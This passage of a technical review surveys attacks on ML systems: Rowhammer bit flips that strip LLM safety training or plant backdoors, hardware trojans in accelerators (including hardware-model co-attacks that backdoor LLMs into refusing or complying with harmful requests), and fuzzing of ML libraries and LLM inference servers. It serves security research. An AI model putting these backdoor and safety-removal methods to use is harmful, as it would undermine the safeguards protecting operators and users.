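Flips can also change a model's behaviour while leaving it useful. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) simulated 5 to 25 flips in ten 16-bit language models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The flips removed much of the effect of safety training. The models gave harmful responses to 80% to 98% of test requests, up from an average of 9%, while their accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

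### Backdoors from a single flip

A backdoored model gives the answer the attacker wants when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture, and works normally otherwise. Earlier methods of planting backdoors in stored weights needed roughly 10 to 100 bit flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to one flip in image classifiers with 32-bit weights.

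In their illustration, a flip changes a weight in the final layer from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron feeding that weight normally has a value of about 0.1, so the flip adds 0.075 to a class's score. The trigger raises the neuron's value to 10, so the weight then contributes 15 to the score. In simulations on four image datasets, triggered pictures got the chosen label 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports a similar result for quantised image classifiers, with 98.9% average success and no average loss of accuracy.

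Some of a backdoor's effect comes from the trigger alone. In the illustration, the trigger would add 7.5 to the score even if the weight were still 0.75. A fair test of a backdoor should therefore measure how often the trigger fools the undamaged model.

### Quantisation and model size

Quantisation protects a model mainly against bit flips in random places. Most quantised models still have a weak spot because they keep a few numbers in a wider format. These include biases (constants added to a neuron's sum) and the normalisation weights that rescale values between a language model's layers.

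*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random flips in a model's 8-bit weights with random flips in its wide-format numbers. In ResNet-18, a flip in the wide-format numbers typically cut accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights typically did nothing. Random flips across a whole model seem so harmless because most of them land in the 8-bit weights, which held at least 90% of the bits in each of the six image and speech classifiers studied.

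They then simulated an attacker who targets the wide-format numbers but does not care which of their bits flip. The attack reduced the six classifiers and four language models to guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and successful runs typically needed no more than 24 flips. Storing the ordinary weights in 6 or 4 bits gave little protection, because the biases and normalisation weights stayed in the wider format.

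A larger model is not clearly safer. Hong and colleagues found that doubling the width of a classifier's layers left the proportion of vulnerable weights almost unchanged. Rakin and colleagues broke ResNet-18 with 13 flips and the larger ResNet-50 with 11. Coalson and colleagues needed 20 flips for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 18 for the one with 70 billion, but they found that models whose developers had used more kinds of safety training usually took somewhat more flips.

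### What real memory allows

Most of these simulations assume that the attacker knows the weights. This is reasonable for a service that runs a public model, but less so for a private or modified one. When Coalson and colleagues chose which bits to flip using an earlier training stage of Tulu3-8B, the finished model gave harmful responses to 70% of requests, compared with 87% when they chose the bits using the finished model itself. When they chose bits using a small Qwen2 model and flipped them in a larger one, the rate was only 16%.

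Many simulations also let the attacker flip any bit. In real memory, only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. An attacker has to move the part of the model that contains the target bit onto a page of memory, usually 4 KiB, that has a weak cell at that bit's position.

Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for very resistant memory, in which one cell in 100 million can flip. An attacker who has tested 1 GiB of memory has 262,144 pages to choose from. The chance that at least one page has a weak cell at a particular position is about 0.26% (262,144 × 10⁻⁸). For 28 exact positions on separate pages, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. If any bit of the wide-format numbers will do, the chance is at least 94.8% for each of the six classifiers. The calculation assumes that weak cells are scattered evenly and independently, but it shows that the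 number of flips an attack needs is a poor guide to its difficulty, because the number of positions that would work can matter more.

The tested DDR4 main memory was much weaker, with about 37 weak cells per million. By the same formula, an attacker with 1 GiB to choose from would almost always find a page for one exact flip, though 28 exact flips would still be practically impossible. One-flip attacks are therefore plausible on such memory, but hammering one cell in weak chips tends to flip others nearby, which is another problem for the attacker.

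In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) had already called software simulations of backdoors "often unrealistic in practice" and planted a backdoor through physical memory. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of unwanted flips on three DDR4 modules. They tested the one-flip backdoor by Li and colleagues on a 32-bit VGG-16. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67% on the three modules, and the trigger worked 70% to 86% of the time. An operator would probably notice such a loss of accuracy. The exact figures deserve some caution because Roy and colleagues were comparing a competing method with their own.

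Their own method accounts for all the expected flips on a page when choosing where to put the weights. It achieved about 90% success on all three modules while keeping accuracy above 83%, but it required more than one flip. The 8-bit ResNet-20, for example, received between 70 and 86. The trigger alone fooled the undamaged ResNet-20 62% of the time in the 8-bit version and 49% in the 32-bit version, so the flips added less than the 90% success rate suggests.

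Five of these papers include attacks on physical memory:

| Study | Memory | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Main memory | 12 image and speech classifiers, 8-bit | Accuracy close to guessing |
| Tol and colleagues | Main memory | Image classifier, 8-bit | Working backdoor |
| Coalson and colleagues | GDDR6 on an Nvidia GPU | Five language models, 16-bit | Harmful responses to 69–91% of test requests |
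| Roy and colleagues | Three DDR4 modules | Image classifiers, 8-bit and 32-bit | Backdoor with about 90% success |
| Abumandour and colleagues | DDR4 | Six classifiers and four language models, mostly 8-bit | Accuracy within 2.2 points of guessing |

In their reported experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer using records of real flips from 12 memory set-ups, rather than attacking physical memory. Even a simulated attacker who could not control where the flips landed damaged a 32-bit VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 attempts. Wang and colleagues left physical attacks out of their study.

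The physical test by Abumandour and colleagues is the strongest evidence that an attacker doesn't need access to the weights or the ability to choose freely which bits to flip. The attacker still had to know the model's structure, run a program on the same server and influence where the operating system placed the model in memory. The attack caused between 2 and 14 flips on average in the classifiers and about 125 to 130 in the language models. It makes a model useless, which is much easier to notice than a backdoor. Reloading the model from an intact file restores the weights.

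## Prototypes: hardware trojans built into machine learning accelerators

Rowhammer attackers depend on weak memory cells, which differ from chip to chip. An attacker who can change a chip's design avoids this problem, because the added circuit works the same way in every copy. Researchers have designed several such hardware trojans for accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of machine learning. The prototypes described here exist only in simulation or on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can change by loading a file.

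### Triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which detects some condition, and a payload, which does the harm once that condition holds. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025), a paper on finding trojans, gives an example for an ordinary processor in which the trigger is a counter. When the counter passes 100, the payload replaces the next instruction with one that interrupts the program.

The trigger condition has to be rare, or ordinary testing would reveal the trojan. If a trigger fires only on one particular 32-bit number, a random number has a 1 in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of matching it. A million random tests would then have about a 0.02% chance of setting off the trojan.

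The two parts can sit in different places in an accelerator:

| Place | Possible trigger | Possible payload |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-and-add units | A rare combination of inputs | A wrong product or sum |
| Activation circuits | Unusual values in chosen neurons | A changed value for the next layer |
| Weight memory | A request for particular addresses | False weights in place of the real ones |
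| Memory controller | A particular load instruction or pattern of accesses | Substituted or misdirected data |
| Firmware | An update or a hidden instruction | New settings for a trojan elsewhere on the chip |

In the earlier bit-flip example, the neuron multiplied an input of 0.8 by a weight of 0.5. A trojan in the multiplier could make it return something other than 0.4 for those two numbers, without changing the stored weight of 0.5.

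Firmware is the software built into a chip to control it. Malicious firmware could activate a hardware trojan, though as software it is not strictly one itself. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) cites an attack of roughly this kind on Gemmini, a program that generates accelerator designs. Hidden instructions made the accelerator change individual bits of a model's parameters.

### Who could insert a trojan

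Most companies don't make a chip by themselves. They license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called IP cores, combine them with their own designs, and often pay a foundry to manufacture the chip. *SALTY* (2025), another paper on detection, lists a malicious IP core vendor, a rogue employee at the design company and an untrusted foundry as possible attackers. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, add someone who intercepts the design files in transit between companies. An attacker can also change an FPGA's circuit after the device is in use by replacing the file that defines the circuit.

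These attackers know different things about the model. A vendor of general-purpose blocks may finish its work before anyone has trained the model that will run on them, so its trojan has to be adaptable. A supplier who builds an accelerator for one customer's model may receive the weights with the order, in which case the trojan can be very small.

### A trojan for one known model

Clements and Lao (2018) presented *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work to consider hardware trojans in neural networks. They assumed that a designer had permanently wired a finished model into a chip and sent the design out for manufacture. The attacker therefore knew the model's structure and every weight, but had none of the training or test data.

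The attacker picks a trigger picture and a layer to alter, then runs the picture through the model and records the values H that leave that layer. The next step is to find a change p, affecting as few neurons as possible, such that

G(H + p) = the attacker's chosen class,

where G is the rest of the network. Finally, the attacker designs a circuit that recognises the values the trigger picture sends into the layer and then adds p. The circuit could do this by altering some multipliers, by altering the activation function, or by switching to a false output.

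Clements and Lao adapted the search for p from a method for making adversarial examples. But their attack applies the perturbation inside the network and can leave the picture unchanged, so a robustness certificate does not cover it.

They tested the attack on two seven-layer classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Depending on the layer and settings, the attack produced the intended result on 95% to 100% of trigger pictures, and predictions on ordinary test pictures did not change. The smallest attack altered an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the digit classifier's fifth layer, or about two neurons. Attacks on the photograph classifier generally had to alter more neurons, and in its second layer they had to alter over 200 when the trigger resembled a real photograph.

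Clements and Lao tested their attack only in software simulation. They measured hardware overhead as the share of neurons modified and did not produce a circuit with measurable area or power. Altering just two neurons might still take a lot of circuitry, because the trigger has to recognise a whole pattern of incoming values. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and adds that the design targets one chosen input at a time. An attacker who wanted the model to fail on every picture with a certain sticker would need a much more complicated trigger.

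### A trojan that the attacker programs later

Most accelerators are built to run more than one model, so Warnecke and colleagues split the attack into two stages. The attacker first adds an inactive trojan to the accelerator's design. Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains the model, works out a backdoor for it and loads the backdoor into the trojan. The trojan then swaps a few of the model's weights for malicious ones each time the model runs.

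The weights have to be few because the trojan must store them on the chip. Warnecke and colleagues called the result a minimal backdoor. If w is the original set of weights, δ the changes and T a patch added to a picture, the task is to

minimise the number of non-zero entries in δ, so that
f(x; w + δ) = "stop" and f(x + T; w + δ) = "right of way"

for the pictures x of stop signs that the attacker uses. They changed only weights in the final layer and designed the patch to excite one neuron strongly, so that most of the necessary changes were to weights connected to that neuron. They didn't need the original training data. Thirty photographs of stop signs from around their city were enough.

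Quantisation made it harder to keep the number of changed weights small. Minimising that number directly produced a backdoor that needed only two changes for a 90% success rate with the largest patch. But the two new weights were so large that they altered the scale shared with other weights, which changed 43,739 stored values. Penalising the total size of the changes instead produced a backdoor with seven changed weights, and quantisation altered no others.

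One prototype puts the trojan into the DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on an FPGA board. The DPU cannot hold a whole model, so it repeatedly loads small batches of weights from main memory. The trojan compares the address of each load with a stored list. When an address matches, the trojan replaces selected 16-byte lines as they enter the chip's own memory, before any calculation starts.

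The attack therefore has two triggers. A memory address activates the circuit whenever the target model runs. Only a picture containing the patch then activates the backdoor in the altered weights.

On the board, the seven-change backdoor worked less reliably than it had before quantisation, so Warnecke and colleagues added more changes. With 30 changes, a patch covering 6.25% of the picture made the model misread stop signs 78.15% of the time. Beyond about 40 changes, the rate levelled off at 83%. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures stayed around 94%, close to the clean quantised model's 94.49%. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and added no delay.

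The paper reports the 30 changes as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this seems to be their share of the final layer, since 30 is 0.069% of the 43,739 values mentioned above. The whole network has millions of weights, so the changes would be a far smaller share of it.

Inspecting the model file will not reveal the trojan, because the file is unchanged. Its cryptographic checksum is correct, and its weights contain no backdoor for a scanner to find. The malicious values exist only inside the accelerator while the model is running. Testing the accelerator's accuracy would not help much either, because the small loss looks like the normal effect of quantisation. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantised model in software. That could reveal a discrepancy, but presumably only if some of the test images contained something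 close to the patch.

Warnecke and colleagues did not build one part of the planned attack, the hidden mechanism an attacker would need to load the backdoor into a fixed chip after manufacture. They used an FPGA, so they could load a new circuit file instead. They also acknowledge that shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator would stop the trojan from finding the right ones.

### Splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip

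More recent designs make the trojan smaller by moving most of the attack logic into the model. In *HAMLOCK*, the attacker edits up to three neurons in an image classifier to produce unusually high values when a small square appears in the image. On its own, the edited model still gives the right label. The trojan checks only the sign bit or the exponent bits of those neurons' values, and if the values are high enough, it raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

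Amgain and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. With one edited neuron and the trojan active, every triggered picture got the attacker's label. With three edited neurons, 93% to 100% did. Without the trojan, at most 0.6% did. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points. They also synthesised the circuit, using design software to translate it into logic gates and estimate its size and power use, but did not manufacture a chip. The circuit took up between 71 and 100 square micrometres in a 45-nanometre process, at most about 0.1% of the area of the accelerators they considered, but the three-neuron version raised power use by 3.4% in the smallest accelerator.

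Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, extended the idea to language models. Raising one score is enough to change the label of a picture, but it won't produce a sensible paragraph. They therefore edited the model's weights to include the malicious response, which stays inactive until the trojan supplies an internal signal that ordinary text is very unlikely to produce.

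The trigger compares pairs of values at a chosen layer of the model. If h is the list of those values, the trojan makes up to eight checks of the form "is h₁₂ greater than h₅₀?" and fires only if all the results match the attacker's plan. The edited model produces those results when it processes the trigger word. The payload then overwrites a handful of values in later layers once, and the edited weights complete the attack.

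The attack assumes a supplier who receives a customer's model and delivers it on a custom accelerator, and who can therefore alter both. With the trojan active, Qwen2.5-3B refused 99.9% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, and Llama-2-7B refused 99.7%. Without the trojan, the edited models refused 3.3% and 9.4%, respectively. A second version of the attack made the models comply with harmful requests about 82% of the time. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, success rates ranged from 78% to 96% across three tasks.

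The trigger can also be a word that the model writes itself. An accelerator handles the user's prompt and the model's reply in separate phases, so the trojan can ignore the prompt and respond only to the reply. For example, if a user asked for an AI assistant recommendation, the attack would begin when the model named a certain company. Checking prompts for trigger words would not prevent this. This version worked more than 99% of the time in the main test, but it also raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate for ordinary requests from 10.4% to 17.4%, which users might well notice.

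The evidence for the circuit is much weaker than for the edited models. Amgain and colleagues added the trojan to an open-source FPGA design for a tiny Llama-style model with about 260,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the smallest model in the main tests. They simulated the logic and prepared the design for a particular FPGA. In simulation, the circuit overwrote the right values, but they state that this result confirms the hardware's function "rather than semantic attack success". They report no test in which a physical accelerator ran one of the larger models and gave the attacker's response.

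The trojan's reported size is also hard to interpret. It added four lookup tables, the small configurable units that make up an FPGA's logic, and six one-bit storage cells to a design with about 233,000 lookup tables. Comparing even one pair of 32-bit numbers normally takes more than four lookup tables, so the figure is probably a net change after the design software saved some elsewhere. The trojan may still be tiny, but the figure isn't an exact measure of its size.

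Testing the model and the accelerator together sometimes exposes a split backdoor. One existing test caught 93% to 97% of the triggered harmful requests when the malicious reply began immediately, but only 5% to 12% when the researchers delayed the reply by 32 tokens (words or parts of words).

### A trojan from the design software

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed and colleagues assumed that an attacker had tampered with FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained neural network into an FPGA accelerator with separate circuitry for each layer. The tampered compiler added a trojan to the final layer of each accelerator it produced, which outputs the class scores. The attack involves neither a malicious foundry nor an edited model.

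The trigger counts inferences, the individual runs of the model. In one version the payload acts on every fifth inference, and in another on the fifth and all later ones. The payload can raise or lower one class's score, or swap the scores of two classes.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the accelerators on a PYNQ-Z1 FPGA board. The most damaging trojan made the model give the same answer to every picture after the first few. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10% on small photographs, no better than guessing. The mildest trojan lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The trojans increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.7% in the digit accelerator and 2.5% in the larger one, but barely changed speed or power use.

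FINN's own checks missed the trojan because they run a single input through the design and reset it each time, so the counter never reaches five. Anyone who tried a few dozen pictures on the finished board would notice the most damaging version, but an attacker could set the counter to trigger the trojan only after a million.

Few of the published trojans so far target language models or other newer designs. Ahmed and colleagues also cite recent attacks on accelerators for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These attacks greatly reduced accuracy with little extra hardware. Another trojan they cite, ShrinkBox, alters the boxes a driving system draws around objects, so the system misjudges distances and warns the driver late or not at all.

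### What has been built

The five main prototypes provide different levels of evidence:

| Study | Simulated | Ran on an FPGA | Manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao, 2018 | Altered neurons in two image classifiers | No | No |
| Warnecke and colleagues, 2023 | Search for small backdoors in several classifiers | Yes, with a traffic-sign classifier | No |
| Amgain and colleagues, 2025 | Attack on image classifiers; circuit synthesised for a fixed chip | No | No |
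| Amgain and colleagues, 2026 | Attack on language models; circuit logic in a tiny model | No run reported; design prepared for one | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2026 | None of the main results | Yes, with two image classifiers | No |

The FPGA tests are the strongest evidence that a trojan can work in a complete accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their design would carry over easily to fixed chips, and point out that Google's TPU has a similar architecture. This is plausible, since a circuit that compares addresses and swaps data does not require an FPGA. But they did not test the design on a fixed chip, which would need the hidden loading mechanism they left out.

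Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) note in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that a commercial system-on-chip can have millions of internal connections, while public collections of example trojans use far smaller circuits. They generated trojan-like patterns in larger designs, and the leading machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find them. A larger design makes a trojan easier to hide, but it may make it harder for an attacker to find the right place to put one.

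### Trojans in GPUs

None of these prototypes is a trojan in an actual GPU, though someone may have built one. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists trojans in GPUs and TPUs as a way to corrupt models, plant backdoors or extract information. The passage cites a 2021 paper but describes no working example.

The closest example, described in *Network-on-Chip Firewall* (2014), does not involve machine learning. The paper used a hardware block to stand in for a "hypothetical malicious GPU" in a phone or similar device. This block read the memory that holds the screen image. When it found a special value there, it treated the nearby data as a command and placed a keylogger in the operating system's memory. As a defence, the paper proposes restricting which parts of memory the GPU can reach, much as an IOMMU does in larger computers.

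A trojan that targeted a particular model would be harder to design for a GPU than for a FINN accelerator. In a FINN accelerator, the final layer has its own circuitry, so the attacker knows where the scores will appear. A GPU uses the same multipliers for every layer of every model, as well as for graphics and scientific computing, and nothing in a multiplier's inputs identifies the layer they belong to.

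The trojan would have to identify the model from the values, addresses or instructions passing through the chip, and ordinary software updates can change all of these. A new version of an inference server may store the weights at different addresses, which would defeat a trojan like the one in the DPU. A new numerical library may divide the same multiplication among the GPU's cores differently. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights changes the values. A server may also process several people's requests together, so a trojan meant for one of them would have to keep their data apart.

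The 2025 paper by Amgain and colleagues excludes commercial GPUs because they are not designed for the small, low-power devices it studies, but it discusses accelerators that run many different models. The attacker would put trojans in a few of the accelerator's processing units, then use the compiler to send the edited neurons' calculations to those units. Amgain and colleagues expect this to take "minimal effort" for an attacker who controls the vendor's hardware and software.

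That is a large condition, and they did not test the idea on such a chip. It also weakens the case for using a trojan, because someone who controls a GPU's compiler or driver can already change a model's results in software. A trojan would mainly help such an attacker survive a software replacement or pass a software inspection, but this one would stop working if the operator installed a clean compiler.

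Less selective attacks should be easier. A GPU trojan that caused errors after a certain number of operations, or copied memory when a special value appeared, would not need to recognise any model. The 2014 design worked roughly this way. Such a trojan could still work after many software changes, but the attacker would have less control over whom it harmed.

### How realistic the attackers are

Warnecke and colleagues admit that their attacker needs considerable abilities. The attacker must alter an accelerator before or during manufacture, then later gain access to a device that contains it, extract the model, build a backdoor and load it. For a car, they suggest that the last steps could happen during a routine inspection, through a break-in or over a network.

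They reply that states and multinational corporations could do all this, especially against military and aerospace systems. One group could alter the chip and another could build the backdoor, without either knowing the details of the other's work. An attacker could put the inactive trojan in every car and load the backdoor into only a few. They also point to the large sums governments have spent on domestic chip production, partly out of concern about the supply chain.

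The reply is convincing that a state could carry out this attack, since one that can influence a chip supplier can probably also get access to a parked car. The spending shows that governments take the threat seriously, but not that anyone has carried out such an attack. It is less clear why an attacker would choose this method, because someone who can reprogram a car's accelerator may also be able to replace its model file, which is much simpler. The trojan is worth the extra trouble mainly when the owner checks the model carefully but trusts the chip.

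The two attacks from 2026 require less of an attacker. In one, a supplier who handles both the model and the accelerator can act alone and doesn't need to access the device again. The other tampers with a compiler, which is an ordinary software supply-chain attack and doesn't involve a foundry. Both apply most directly to custom accelerators, especially on FPGAs, and much less to GPUs that a buyer installs and programs independently.

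Amgain and colleagues support their assumptions by citing reports of backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in a Cisco module that checks a device's software at start-up. Neither was a machine learning accelerator, and elsewhere they call the Cisco case a vulnerability, which is not the same as a deliberate trojan. They also acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving deep learning accelerators. This is only weak evidence that trojans are absent, because they are built to avoid notice, but without such observations the case that they are a threat rests on what attackers could do.

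## Laboratory tests: malformed inputs against machine learning software

An attacker needs access to the supply chain to plant a chip trojan, but can exploit many software flaws just by sending a file or a request. Researchers can look for these flaws on their own computers by fuzzing. A fuzzer is a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, runs the target program on each, and records crashes and other failures.

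The simplest fuzzers change bytes at random, but most programs reject the results at the first check. If an image decoder accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches, and it keeps any input that reaches new code to change further. If the decoder checks the four bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can find each in turn, in a few thousand tries overall.

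This works well on decoders, which contain many such checks, but poorly on models. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that almost every picture given to a digit classifier goes through the same calculations. The fuzzer therefore cannot measure its progress and can miss even a division by zero. Wrong answers are also hard to detect, because a program that misclassifies a picture keeps running normally.

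### Turning a wrong answer into a crash

A fuzzer that looks only for crashes misses inputs that produce wrong answers. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Summoning Demons* with a method they called steered fuzzing. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV's face detector found a face. They then altered the test program to exit without reporting a crash if the decoder crashed, but to crash on purpose if the detector found no face. A standard fuzzer would then find pictures that fooled the detector.

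After generating 10.1 million altered versions, the fuzzer produced a valid JPEG file that Google Photos displayed correctly but OpenCV decoded wrongly, and the detector missed the face. The method succeeded in all five trials.

Stevens and colleagues also examined Malheur, a tool that groups malware by its behaviour, and Scikit-Learn, a Python library of learning algorithms. They found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in libarchive (which Malheur uses to unpack files) and one in Scikit-Learn. Their fuzzer did not work with Python, so they found the Scikit-Learn bug by reading the code.

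One Malheur bug let a corrupt archive overwrite the measurements of other files in memory. An attacker could then change how Malheur grouped files the attacker had not supplied, whereas an adversarial example normally affects only the system's output for that example. The demonstration turned off address randomisation, a standard protection that makes it hard to predict where data sits in memory. A real attacker would probably have needed a second flaw to get past this protection.

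Three of the seven bugs received CVE identifiers, and all three could allow code execution or denial of service. The bugs that only produced wrong answers received none, and developers marked many of them "won't fix". CVE lists from that period therefore probably undercount the flaws that most affect the correctness of a model's output.

### Flaws in borrowed code

Later in 2017, Xiao and colleagues tested TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7, and the outside libraries that their sample applications used. Fifteen of the flaws they found received CVE identifiers, and all were in the outside libraries, including 11 in OpenCV. Even a careful review of the frameworks' own code would have missed them.

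For 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities, the listed threat was a crash or another denial of service. One of these was in NumPy, a numerical library, where an empty list of numbers could send a function into an infinite loop. Xiao and colleagues used a specially made sound file to hang a sound classifier built on TensorFlow.

The two studies differ in how far they took each kind of attack:

| Effect | Stevens and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
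|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | Crashed OpenCV with 3,197 different images | Hung a sound classifier |
| Forced wrong answer | Hid a face from a detector; changed how Malheur grouped files | Argued that it was possible |
| Takeover | Listed as the effect of two flaws | Took control of a machine running a Caffe classifier |

Xiao and colleagues wrote that Stevens and colleagues had not found flaws that OpenCV's developers confirmed. Stevens and colleagues reported that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three flaws and promised to address them. Both accounts can be true only if acknowledging a report does not amount to confirming it. Either way, the takeover by Xiao and colleagues is the stronger evidence, because they carried it out from start to finish on a machine learning program.

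### Two pictures that need different repairs

A picture that exploits a decoder bug can look just like an adversarial example. Let b be the bytes of an image file, D the decoder and f the model, so that the system computes f(D(b)). A decoder exploit makes D malfunction, whereas D correctly decodes an adversarial example into an array close to that of the original picture, and f then gives it the wrong label.

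Suppose an exploit picture and an adversarial picture both hide the same person's face from a detector. If the operator installs a corrected decoder, the detector should find the face in the exploit picture. It will still miss the face in the adversarial picture, which does not rely on a flaw in the decoder.

Operators commonly improve a model's robustness by retraining it on perturbed pictures with the right labels. If the operator does this without changing the decoder, the model may recognise the face in the adversarial picture, but the decoder will still garble the malformed one, because training cannot restore parts of a face that never reach the model. If the malformed file exploits an overflow to take over the server, the attack may succeed before the model runs.

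Stevens and colleagues noted that their face-hiding picture did not depend on the learned model. The same picture should therefore work against other models that use the same decoder, although the team did not test this.

They suggested screening images by opening them with another library and rejecting any that failed to load. Of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, only seven passed this test, or 0.22% (the paper gives 0.0022%, apparently by mistake). But the face-hiding picture also passed, because it was a valid file. Comparing the arrays decoded by the two libraries could reveal it, though the comparison would have to allow for small, harmless differences.

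### Testing servers that have no single right answer

Some bugs in inference servers for language models appear only when certain requests overlap. GRIEF, a fuzzer built by Zhao and colleagues, looks for these bugs by running timed scripts in which several clients send well-formed requests, cancel them, disconnect or wait. It keeps the scripts that cause odd behaviour or put unusual pressure on the server, and builds new ones from them by changing the timing, adding or removing events, and joining parts of different scripts.

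A language model can answer the same question in many acceptable ways, so GRIEF cannot check replies against a list of right answers. It first looks for failures it can detect without one, such as a crash, a request that never finishes, a very slow first word, or memory the server does not release. It can also inspect the server's KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save the model from reprocessing text, for signs that one request has reused another's data.

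For suspicious replies, GRIEF compares the server with itself. It runs the script again under controlled conditions, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. If the text differs, GRIEF goes to the first token that changed and calculates

Δ = log p(new token) − log p(original token),

where both probabilities come from the second run. It dismisses the difference if the original token was still among the most likely few and Δ is below a set threshold.

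For example, the original run might have produced "63" where the second run produced "87". If the second run gave "87" a probability of 0.48 and "63" a probability of 0.46, Δ would be about 0.04. Small rounding differences could have changed which one was chosen, so this would normally count as a false alarm. If the probabilities were 0.97 and 0.001, Δ would be about 6.9, and rounding would be a poor explanation for the difference.

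Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model with half a billion weights. Two of the 15 potential vulnerabilities mentioned earlier received CVE identifiers. The breakdown by type covers only 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or poor separation of requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
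| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRIEF found the crash in SGLang in about two minutes. The crash involved adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. Certain combinations of valid requests made the server's list of active adapters not match the ones it had loaded, and the server shut down. Each kind of request was harmless alone, so testing them separately would not have exposed the bug.

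A single attacking client caused the slowdown in vLLM, with no more than one request in progress at a time. Eight other clients had completed 3,618 requests before the attack, but during 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received even a first token. The server reported no error, and its speed returned to normal when the attack stopped.

### A disputed bug

The evidence for one of the corruption bugs is less settled. Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school arithmetic problems while another request ran. One problem required adding 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 when it ran alone, but in all ten trials with the attacking request it left out the 24 and answered 63. An ordinary request run alongside the problem did not cause such errors.

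They then replaced the text of the attacking request with unrelated text, and the wrong answers did not change. An attacker could therefore disrupt an answer but not choose what it would say. This result also casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' description of the bug as copying a value from another request.

By August 2026 the flaw's CVE record was tagged "disputed", according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, notes that the proposed patch did not work and quotes a third party who suggests a harmless cause. vLLM processes requests in groups, and a different grouping may use different GPU kernels, which round numbers differently.

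Rounding would explain why the text of the attacking request made no difference. It explains less well why answers stayed stable alongside ordinary requests, unless those requests led to a different grouping. vLLM has a setting meant to make results independent of grouping, and repeating the experiment with it turned on would help test this explanation.

Whatever the outcome, users in the same group can receive each other's data. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes a different vLLM flaw, since fixed, in which a number too large for its allotted space could give one user part or all of another user's result.

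### How many bugs matter for security

Fuzzers detect particular kinds of failure, so their results do not represent bugs in general. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, instead sampled bug reports from five projects: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. Of the 929 bugs they classified, 65% caused crashes, 13% unexpected output, 11% feature failures, 6% abnormal performance and 4% hangs. The remaining 1% were silent errors, which produced no visible warning.

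The study did not count how many of these bugs had security consequences. About 240 of the 603 crashes happened during installation or model conversion, before the server could receive requests from strangers. Another 393 bugs, or 42% of all the bugs, caused crashes or hangs while the software was loading or serving a model. That percentage is a generous upper estimate of the share that a remote attacker could use to stop a server, because many of the 393 were probably start-up failures caused by an unsupported model or an incompatible library, which an outsider cannot trigger.

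Only 10 bugs, or about 1%, came from the server failing to check or interpret a request properly. In one, a malformed setting in a request made llama.cpp hang. These are the clearest potential security flaws, but some may have been harmless, so 1% is not a firm minimum for the share of bugs that are security flaws. Bugs with other causes could also be dangerous, such as the 39 that involved mistakes in handling simultaneous work, the kind of problem that GRIEF looks for.

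The true share for remote attacks on availability is therefore probably well below 42%, but the study does not determine it precisely. Public bug reports may also undercount security flaws, since projects often ask people to report those privately.

Silent errors are easy to undercount too. *Ekka* (2026), a paper on diagnosing them, collected 90 from vLLM and SGLang alone, while Liu and colleagues found 12 in their whole sample. The two studies probably define the term differently, and *Ekka* searched specifically for such errors. An attacker who could trigger a silent error might corrupt answers without alerting the operator, though such an error is not necessarily a security flaw.

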